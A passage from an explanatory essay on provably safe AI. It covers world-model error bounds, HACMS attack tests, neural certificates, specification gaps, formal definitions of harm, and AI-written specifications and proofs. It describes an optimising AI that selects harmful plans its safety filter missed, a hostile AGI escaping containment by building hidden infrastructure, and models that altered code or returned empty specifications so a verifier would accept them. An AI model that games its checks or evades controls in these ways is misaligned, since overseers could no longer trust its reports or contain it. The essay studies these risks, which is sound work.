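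Hatfield-Dodds complained that the 2024 framework leaves the problem of safety unsolved and has only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means directly listing what could go wrong and why. But a list of threats is an informal world model, with the same risk of omissions. There is more reason to prefer a formal model where engineers can measure its errors, as they can with a pump or a wing.

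### How accurate the model has to be

Dickson wrote that supporters wanted failure rates of zero. A commenter objected that the 2024 framework requires only a bound on the probability of harm. Dickson answered that in the cases that matter the bound would have to be very close to zero, since a DNA synthesiser that makes a weapon 1% of the time is useless. Both were right, and the framework's formula for repeated steps shows how close to zero the bound has to be.

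It puts the chance of staying safe for n steps at no less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest chance of the world model being wrong at any step, given that it has been right so far. A controller that makes one decision a second reaches a million steps in under 12 days. The table gives the guarantee for a million steps at several error rates, and the number of trials needed to support each rate by testing alone.

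| Error rate per step, ε | Lower bound on safety over a million steps | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.905 | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.990 | 300 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 3 billion |

The last column follows from the same formula. Suppose engineers compare the model with reality N times and never find an error. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − ε)ᴺ. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, they need this chance to be at most 0.05, which gives

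N ≥ ln(20)/ε ≈ 3/ε.

For ε = 10⁻⁹, that means about three billion independent trials without a failure. One machine running one trial a second would take 95 years. A thousand machines could finish in about five weeks, but machines in the same city share the same weather, so their trials are not independent.

Testing alone will rarely justify the accuracy that long guarantees need, and critics are right to ask where else it would come from. For some systems, supporters can point to well-tested theory. An engineer who knows how much water the widest pipe into a tank can carry can set a limit on the inflow without three billion trials, because people have already tested the underlying theory of fluids in many other settings. There is no comparable theory of what people do after reading a chatbot's answer.

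An adversary can make a very rare failure likely, for example with a Rowhammer attack. The formula still holds, but only if ε accounts for the attacker.

### Aircraft under attack

The supporters' best physical evidence comes from HACMS, the DARPA programme that the 2015 agenda mentioned as a promising start. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how its researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people. A team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before and after the rebuild. They had the source code, all the documents and six weeks for each attempt.

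Before the work began, the hackers broke into every vehicle. They took over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. For the next attempt, the researchers had written about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and proved three things about the quadcopter:

- its software never misuses memory, which rules out a large class of attacks;
- it ignores every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials;
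- every valid message that reaches it eventually gets to the motor controller.

The hackers failed to break in. In the next phase, the researchers added an unverified camera system running on Linux and gave the hackers full control of it. The seL4 kernel isolated the camera system from the flight software. During one flight the hackers destroyed the camera software from inside, and the quadcopter flew on as before. On the helicopter, they could not break out of the camera system either, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled.

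These results counter the view that verification works only on toy systems. They also show how a verified component can restrain an unverified one, as a gatekeeper must. In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, which overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Neither malware from a disloyal mechanic nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave that area. This is an outcome in the physical world, although it depends on the aircraft correctly determining its location.

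The proofs had the limits critics would expect. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and excluded physical attacks. A jammer could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter, which is why the third property covers only messages that arrive. The failed attack was also only a test, and six weeks of human effort is weak evidence of what a more capable AI might find. The proofs also took a lot of work. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years.

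Fisher and colleagues also describe tests of CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly. Researchers ran random programs through various C compilers and found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in a part that nobody had verified and in its model of the hardware. They found no wrong translations in the verified core after about six years of processor time. Both sides could reasonably cite this case, because the proof held everywhere it applied and the failures were in its assumptions.

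ACAS X, another example from aviation, tells pilots how to avoid a collision. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues modelled the motion of two aircraft, proved in which situations a given piece of advice is safe, and compared the results with the real system's advice. They did not verify the system's code. The proofs assume that the aircraft respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical faults, and the team used simulation to study many of the problems the comparison revealed. Two aircraft in an empty sky are about as favourable a case for proof as the physical world offers, since only a few quantities matter and physics limits how fast they change.

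### Certificates for neural controllers

HACMS verified ordinary code. Other researchers work on verifying controllers that are neural networks, usually by finding a certificate, which is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be zero or less at the start, above zero in every unsafe state, and unable to rise above zero while the controller is operating. If these conditions hold, the system can never reach an unsafe state.

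Take a cart that moves towards a wall at speed v, at a distance d, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs v²/4 metres to stop, so a suitable certificate is

B = v²/4 − d.

At 4 metres per second and 5 metres from the wall, B is −1. The controller may take any action while B is below zero, but must brake fully when B reaches zero. As the cart brakes, its stopping distance and its distance to the wall shrink at the same rate, so B, the difference between them, stays at zero and the cart stops just short of the wall. If the floor is wet and the brakes have half their usual strength, the cart starts braking 4 metres away and hits the wall at about 2.8 metres per second, even though the certificate is still valid for a dry floor.

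For harder systems, researchers train a second network as the certificate. A verifier searches for states where a condition fails, the researchers add those states to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applies this approach to systems of many connected parts, such as a line of vehicles in which a small change of speed at the front must not grow as it travels back. The paper reports that no earlier neural certificates were designed for this problem at large scale. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) deals with connected systems whose parts react after a delay.

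Size is the main obstacle. The cart has two quantities to track, while a standard model of a quadcopter has 12, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. If a verifier divided each quantity into 100 ranges and checked every combination, the cart would need 10,000 checks and the quadcopter 10²⁴. At a billion checks a second, checking the quadcopter would take about 30 million years.

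Verifiers therefore try to cover a large region at once by calculating limits on a network's output anywhere in it. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this with linear bounds. Cruder methods lose accuracy quickly. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Omohundro gave the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's separately can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. If every layer of a network made the limits twice as wide as necessary, they would be about a billion times too wide after 30 layers. Better methods keep track of how quantities depend on each other, but the computation they need rises steeply with the size of the network.

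Some researchers now have language models propose the certificates. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), automatic solvers or Lean then check them, so nobody has to trust the language model. Using language models may make the search much faster, but it doesn't help if no certificate of the chosen form exists. *LLM2Cert* cites a 2026 paper about a stable system with only two variables that has no polynomial certificate. Every one of these proofs also still assumes that the equations of motion are correct.

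### The positions in 2025 and 2026

The two sides have moved somewhat closer since Dickson's essay. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), by a supporter, takes a position that Dickson could accept almost entirely. It concedes that proofs give assurance between a program and its specification but not "between the spec and the world". It treats formal methods as one of several imperfect layers of protection and aims at securing important software. As an example, it quotes a safety researcher whose survival plan depends on SSH, the program engineers use to log in to remote computers.

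In 2024, Omohundro described his goal as protecting infrastructure from attack, with proofs that specified adversaries cannot, for instance, steal cryptographic keys. A critic replied that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the most dangerous period would be before that was in place. Even correct proofs about all the world's power grids might therefore fail to contain an AI system that doesn't need those grids.

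*Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes a different case, arguing that proof can help people supervise AI systems that produce more work than anyone can read. A person checks the short statement of what has to hold, and software checks the long proof. The person still has to decide "whether the question is the right question". This claim is more modest than a guarantee about outcomes, and none of Dickson's objections applies to it.

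Some sceptics of proof think AI is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but on the website of their 2025 book they answer no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think a proof of good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the real world works. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence instead. Tegmark and Omohundro would agree about the danger, but would say that a proof need only cover what the machines around the AI allow it to do.

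The bet over the lock is the only public wager between the two sides with agreed terms. Hatfield-Dodds chose a lock because it reduces the dispute to one small object, with no biology or human behaviour involved. Omohundro had suggested separating the part of a lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a picker could learn nothing from the part within reach. The two sides disagree on questions such as whether a proof could cover every tool a picker might invent.

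In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, the two bettors also agreed that the design must allow at least a thousand different keys and that pickers may study it in advance. If the locks exist by the end of 2026, experts have until the end of 2027 to open one. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail, and loses if anyone succeeds. If the result is unclear, each side gives half its stake to charity. The bet was still open in early October 2026, almost three months before the first deadline.

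## Whether safety can be written as a specification

Even if engineers could build a perfect world model, which critics doubt, and a verifier could use it to work out every consequence of an AI system's actions, someone would still have to specify which consequences are acceptable. Russell and colleagues had already concluded that no proof can check that choice, since "beneficial" has no formal definition. People can only compare the specification with what they want, and they make mistakes in doing so even for tasks that everyone understands.

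### Sorting a list

For a program that should sort a list of numbers into increasing order, a programmer might write the specification "no item in the output is larger than the next one". A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof takes one line, since an empty list has no items to be out of order. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

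This is harder to repair than it looks. For the input [2, 1, 2], the correct output is [1, 2, 2]. Each row of the table adds one condition and shows a wrong output that still meets every condition so far.

| Specification | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| The items are in order | [ ] |
| Also, the output is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Also, every output item occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
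| Also, every input item occurs in the output | [1, 1, 2] |
| The items are in order, and each value occurs as often as in the input | None |

Even the last version has a gap if the program is allowed to change the input list. The program could delete everything in that list and return an empty one, and the two would match. The specification has to refer to the input as it was before the program ran.

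*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) calls a postcondition (a statement of what must be true when a program finishes) "partial" if it covers only some of the intended behaviour. Its example is the same-length rule, which on its own accepts a list sorted in decreasing order. Partial conditions are easier to write but catch fewer errors.

A careful programmer can find the gaps in a specification for sorting by trying examples, because each input has one right output and everybody recognises it. This is harder to do for safety, because an input doesn't have a single right output and people don't all recognise which outputs are safe.

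### Eight levels of specification

Skalse and colleagues ranked specifications by how much safety each kind would give if it worked.

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
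| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks link some human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Formal specifications built from parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive properties, which take great effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context |

As with world models, the text sets no minimum specification level for GS AI. The definition requires a mathematical description of acceptable effects, which rules out Level 0 and seems to rule out Levels 1 and 2, while Levels 3 and above fit. The boundary isn't sharp, because the framework also allows an estimated bound on the probability of harm when nobody can formally define the bad behaviour.

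The sorting specification is at Level 3. At Level 4, a verifier might prove that a car never comes within a metre of anything its network labels as a person. If the network labels a child in a costume as a bush, the proof doesn't cover the child. The specification is broader than one at Level 3, but part of its meaning depends on an unverified network.

A Level 6 specification for a general-purpose assistant would probably need to define harm. Skalse and colleagues cite a definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. Halpern also helped write the framework.

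### A formal definition of harm

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows why harm can't be defined simply as an event that someone would have been better off without. In one of its examples, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack too, so by that definition the heart attack didn't harm him.

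Their own definition uses a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how they affect one another. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, and there is a default utility d, roughly what the person is entitled to expect. An event x harms the person if two things are true of the actual outcome o:

1. u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
2. For some alternative event x′, the fact that x happened rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

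To test for causation, one replaces x with x′ in the model and sees whether o′ follows. Unlike the obvious definition, this test lets one hold other facts fixed as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, and if one holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

The default separates harming someone from failing to help. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who normally gets one, but does not harm a waiter in a country where nobody expects tips. The two cases have the same causal structure and differ only in the default, d. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing d. They regard this as a strength, since a disagreement about harm then shows up as a disagreement about one number. But in a safety specification, somebody has to choose d before the proof begins.

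The result also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its design gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so it steers into a safety fence and injures him. If Bob's default is to be unhurt, the car harmed him. Beckers and colleagues also define "strict" harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. The manufacturer's model includes only the fence and the collision, so the harm isn't strict. Bob adds a third option, an immediate warning, and claims that it would have let him steer clear. If he is right, the harm is strict. A manufacturer could therefore get a more favourable proof by leaving options out of the model.

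*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes cases that are a problem for the definition. In one, a soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The second sharpshooter shoots him. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved the soldier, yet under the definition the officer harmed him, because a rescue would have succeeded if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. The strict version gives the same answer, because the soldier's fate was no better than under the alternative.

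In a more ordinary case, the definition makes the opposite error and misses a harm. Alice steals money from Bob, and a colleague who feels sorry for him gives him the same amount. Bob ends up as well off as he expected to be, so the first condition fails and the theft does not count as harm. One could raise Bob's default, but it would have to rise with the amount Alice stole.

Richens and colleagues prefer to compare the action with a default action, such as not stealing. Beckers and colleagues object that, by this comparison, a doctor who follows the guidelines does no harm even if the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, because following the guidelines is the default. The reply is that the default is only a baseline, and one could choose "no treatment" instead. Each side can handle the other's example by adjusting its default, which suggests that much of the moral judgement lies in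 the choice of default rather than in the formula.

Comparing outcomes with a baseline can also rank options in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with invented figures for three options in latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with a form that resists even strong drugs. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a form that resists weak drugs. The strong drugs harm at most half the patients compared with no treatment, and the weak drugs harm at most half compared with the strong ones. But the weak drugs harm at least two thirds compared with no treatment. A verifier that approved any change expected to help at least as many people as it harms would approve the switch from no treatment to strong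 drugs and then the switch to weak drugs, leaving patients with the option that harms at least two thirds of them compared with where they started.

Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities, which can never rank the options in a circle. If the six possible outcomes score 1 to 6 from worst to best, all three options average 3.5. These scores make the step from death to highly resistant tuberculosis as large as the step from latent disease to a cure with side effects, and few patients would agree with that. Somebody has to choose better scores, and the averages depend on that choice.

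Computation is another limit. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion combinations of facts to consider holding fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect realistic models to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues doubt it, because even a simple model of drug doses includes continuous quantities. The 2015 agenda had warned that an ethical standard may take too much computation to apply in time, so that designers have to settle for an approximation that takes less.

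### Why a good proxy can fail under pressure

Most of these cases are unusual, and a definition that misjudges sharpshooters might still be useful in a hospital. Designers can also use a proxy for harm, something that usually accompanies it and is easier to measure. But a proxy that works well in ordinary use may fail once a capable system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

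Suppose one plan in 100 is harmful, and a filter misses one harmful plan in 1,000. If an AI system chooses its plans without regard to the filter, only one plan in 100,000 is both harmful and approved. Now suppose the system generates 100 million plans and picks the approved plan that best serves its own objective. About 1,000 of those plans are harmful ones that the filter missed. If harmful plans serve the objective best, perhaps because ignoring people's safety takes fewer resources, the system will pick one of those 1,000. The filter is as accurate as before, and a proof that every released plan passed it would still be correct.

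Skalse and colleagues try to reduce this pressure by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely. The dirt-collecting robot can always gain by finding another trick, while the water tank's controller gains nothing more once the level is in range. This helps when the specification is the system's only goal. Usually the system also has a task, and the specification limits how it may do that task, so it can still gain by finding ways around the specification. Skalse and colleagues accept that a specification for a system that plans well may have to be highly accurate.

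Learning the specification from human behaviour does not avoid the problem. A driver who always brakes for pedestrians may care about the pedestrians or about the car's paintwork. More recordings of the same kind will never show which explanation is right, and according to Skalse and colleagues, most data sources leave such ambiguities even with unlimited data. The explanations may predict different behaviour only in unusual situations, which an optimiser might steer towards.

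### The supporters' answers

One way supporters make the task smaller is to specify the whole system instead of each component, as with the minimum-distance rule that Seshia and colleagues recommended for cars. In the 2024 framework's self-driving example, the specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority for when the car cannot obey them all. This works for cars because most of the harm they do is physical and easy to measure. People still have to decide how a rule about solid lines ranks against a rule about leaving room for cyclists, and Russell and colleagues expected that to require ethicists as well as engineers. For a chatbot, specifying the whole system makes the task harder, because the specification has to cover the chatbot's effect on the reader.

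Designers can also choose a conservative condition, one that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. One example from the framework is requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. This would make the system less useful, since even good advice influences the world. It can also be hard to tell whether a condition really is sufficient. For example, a seemingly safe rule against mentioning drug doses would stop a chatbot from telling a parent how many tablets a child can swallow before needing a hospital. In Beckers and colleagues' terms, whether the chatbot's silence harms the child depends on the default.

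Starting with narrow properties is the most convincing of these answers. Secure logins and the DNA synthesiser's list can be specified without a theory of harm, and the helicopter's geofence shows that such properties can be worth having. But a narrow property covers only what is written into it, so a login system that admits only users with the correct credentials will still admit an attacker who has tricked an employee into revealing a password.

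Supporters also expect AI to help write specifications. It could propose drafts, criticise them, and find cases on which two drafts disagree. Finding such cases seems especially promising, because people are often better at judging a case than at reading a formula. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a working tool that does this for software. If a user requests a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder generates several candidates and looks for inputs on which they differ. It might then ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates.

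In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also relies on differences between candidate programs, so it would not flag a mistake that all of them make.

### How good machine-written specifications are

The best evidence on whether AI can write specifications comes from software, because researchers can run a program and see what a specification misses. Lahiri argues that AI coding tools have made specification the main obstacle to reliable software. People now accept code they have not read, and a request such as "remove duplicates" is ambiguous. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader would expect [1, 2, 3, 4] and another [1, 3, 4]. A formal specification determines which result is correct, but only the user can tell whether it matches what they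 meant.

People miss errors here too. Lahiri describes a two-line specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every item in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". An automated test showed that the empty list always satisfies it, as in the sorting example. The specification should also have required every common element to be in the result. This counts against the hope that a person can check a short specification and leave only the long proof to the machine.

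Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, measured the problem on 420 pieces of code from 121 real projects. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if the original code always satisfied it in tests. They counted a correct set as complete if every deliberately broken version of the code, about 24 per piece, violated it.

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Complete at least once in five attempts |
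|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% | 29% |

Claude's specifications were correct more often but complete less often. This can happen because a weak condition is easier to get right, and one that rules nothing out is always correct. Of the 50 gaps that Zhang and Zhai examined, 78% were weak conditions on the value that the code returns, often just a single number or piece of text. Given only the code, Claude wrote complete specifications for 39% of pieces under 20 lines and 8% of those with 40 lines or more. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A short guide to the specification language raised Claude's share of correct specifications to 81%, but its share of complete ones only to 28%.

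A proof does not reveal this weakness. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications for Java code, mostly written by language models older than those two. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

One accepted specification, for code that swaps the case of a letter, had two faults that the verifier did not report. It was too weak, because it required only that a lower-case letter become some capital, so a program that turned every lower-case letter into Q would have passed. It was also too strict, since it excluded inputs such as "+", which the code handles correctly.

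Verifier acceptance is a proxy for a good specification. Two of the methods in the study let a model revise its answer up to ten times until the verifier accepted it, and about a third of their accepted specifications had no postcondition. This could have happened without any intent by the models, because the procedure stops at the first accepted answer even if it is empty.

Better feedback helps AI models write specifications. Misu and colleagues give a specification separate scores for being too weak and too strict. Three coding agents that received these scores wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests they had not seen. The scores agreed with human experts' overall verdict on only 67 of 100 specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) compared specifications by Claude Opus 4.5 with expert solutions for 110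 programs. Test cases exposed faults that the verifier had missed. In four programs, the specification accepted inputs it should have excluded or set requirements for the output that were too strict, and Claude corrected all four after seeing the failed tests.

Machine-written specifications can be useful before they are complete. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs in Java projects. Another system turned the published standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions, from which a tool generated parsers with proofs of correctness. That system had an unusually good starting point, since engineers had already agreed on the formats and written them down in detail.

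All these checks depend on examples with known answers. Philosophers have tested definitions of harm in much the same way, using the Batman and waiter cases, but they don't always agree on the answers. Beckers and colleagues discuss a woman who breaks another woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. One philosopher holds that the rescuer harmed her. Beckers and colleagues reply that it depends on whether a gentler rescue was possible and on what a drowning person can expect.

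## What AI-written proofs have changed

Once people have chosen a model and a specification, they or a computer must still find the proof. In 2015 this took years of expert work even for a program as small as seL4, and the *Survey of research questions* warned that the leading AI teams might find it too expensive. AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs, and supporters of provable safety rely heavily on that progress.

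### Why proofs are hard to find and easy to check

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user states a theorem and then enters the proof step by step. After each step, the software displays what is left to prove. To show that the repaired midpoint program never returns less than a, the user must prove a ≤ a + (b − a)/2. Subtracting a from both sides leaves 0 ≤ (b − a)/2, which follows from the condition a ≤ b. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic.

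Suppose a harder theorem needs 30 steps, with 20 possible steps to try at each point. The kernel only has to check the 30 steps of a finished proof, but finding that proof by trying every sequence could require going through about 10³⁹ of them, which would take over 10²² years at a billion a second.

Good guesses shorten the search for a proof. A neural network that picks a correct step half the time will complete a 30-step proof about once in a billion attempts, while one that is right 90% of the time needs about 24 attempts on average. A moderate improvement at guessing single steps can therefore make a previously infeasible proof practical to find.

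Checking a proof can also require a lot of computing resources. Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a 200-terabyte computer-generated proof. And no program can decide every mathematical statement, however well it guesses, because that would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which Alan Turing proved impossible. Better provers can settle more questions, but nobody can guarantee that they will settle a particular one.

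### Training a prover against a proof assistant

Developers train provers by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it produces more of whatever earns a reward:

1. The network receives a formal statement and writes many attempted proofs.
2. The proof assistant checks each attempt.
3. Accepted proofs earn a reward, and rejected ones earn nothing.
4. The developers adjust the network to make the accepted kind more likely, then repeat the process with harder statements.

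In training, a proof checker has an advantage over human feedback because it doesn't reward a well-written but wrong proof, and people are easier to fool. In February 2026, mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). According to Scientific American, some solutions had looked credible, but experts were questioning them almost as soon as the organisers revealed the answers.

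The method needs a large supply of formal statements, but mathematicians have formalised very little of their subject. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took over 20 person-years. Christian Szegedy, then at Google, wanted AI to learn from ordinary textbooks and papers instead. He called this autoformalisation and argued that it could lead to general reasoning in mathematics and computer science (Szegedy, 2020).

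In the simplest version of his loop, a translator turns a textbook sentence into several candidate formal statements, and a prover tries to prove or refute each one. Both then train on the candidates that are true but not trivial. Filtering for truth removes many bad translations, because textbook statements are nearly always true and garbled versions of them are often false.

Suppose that a quarter of the translations are right, and that the prover can prove 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of right translations among those that pass is then 0.15/(0.15 + 0.075), or two thirds, up from a quarter, which gives the translator better material to train on.

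Szegedy thought that direct translation was fragile. If the filter is too weak, the translator trains on its own mistakes and gets steadily worse. He proposed a less direct version:

1. A network looks at an image of a page and outputs a list of numbers, a point in a space where formal statements with similar meanings lie close together.
2. Another network starts from theorems that already have proofs and derives new ones, choosing steps that lead towards that point.
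3. When a new theorem lands close enough to the point and is not trivial, the system treats it as the formal version of the page.
4. The networks train on the match and start again.

Language models later made direct translation more practical. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues, found that a language model perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems. Training a prover on such translations raised its score on miniF2F, a standard test of competition mathematics, from 29.6% to 35.2%.

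This filter is much less suitable for safety requirements, because nobody knows in advance that a requirement is true of the system. If only 5% of the right translations are provable, since most systems don't meet strict requirements, and the other figures above stay the same, then 14% of the statements that pass are right, a smaller share than before filtering. Selecting for provable statements then favours weak mistranslations, much as "revise until the verifier accepts it" let through specifications with no postcondition.

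### From the Olympiad to open problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) was the first well-known success of this kind of training. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), which summarises the November 2025 paper in *Nature*, reports that the result took several days of computation. AlphaProof had trained on millions of automatically formalised problems, as in Szegedy's loop.

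In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which used a general language model to split a theorem into smaller claims for a specialised prover. It solved 88.9% of the miniF2F problems. Wu and colleagues had solved 35.2% three years earlier, but in a different formal language.

In 2026 researchers moved on from contest problems, which have known answers, to open problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues describe the first large-scale test of whether language models can settle open problems by writing formal proofs. On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its model produced the mathematical arguments, and its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

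All ten results came with Lean proofs. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Quartz (2026) reported that none of the ten proofs contained a "sorry". OpenAI claimed that the computing for each result cost no more than $2,000. As Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that its model spent 88 hours on the solution and 17 hours on formalising and verifying it. Those 17 hours are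 remarkably short compared with the 20 person-years for the Kepler conjecture, even allowing for the differences between the two proofs and Lean's much larger library of existing theorems.

Running time is a poor measure of expense, because a company can run many computers at once. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied the allegations.

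### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

That is about one family for every eleven problems, but it is not a success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wanted OpenAI to publish the failures too.

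About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 had a formal proof and 216 did not. Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about those that had not been checked in Lean.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI said it had found the error in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Lean easily catches this kind of mistake, so the error supports the case for formal proof more than it weakens it. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the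 Lean-verified manuscripts first.

Outsiders had checked only a small part of the collection by then. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his area. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

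OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders could not judge it.

AI systems can certainly find formal proofs of theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove. But it was still unclear at the end of October how many of the 372 families are correct, new and important.

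### From theorems to programs

For AI safety, proofs about software matter more than theorems about numbers. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measures how well language models do "vericoding", writing a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification. The best models of 2025 did well in some languages and badly in others.

| Task | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
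| Complete the proofs of 782 existing Dafny programs | Claude Opus, 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Write a verified program in Dafny | GPT-5, 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Write a verified program in Rust, using the tool Verus | GPT-5, 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Write a verified program in Lean (4,006 tasks) | GPT-5, 38.0% | 41.8% |

In Dafny, automatic solvers fill in most of the small steps, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the table is not a ranking of the languages.

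The 96% that Tegmark quoted in 2025 as a sign of rapid progress is close to the combined score of all the models in the first row, and no single model reached it. The task was also easier than vericoding. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the test supplies the program and the model has to add only the missing annotations, which are hints that help the verifier complete a proof.

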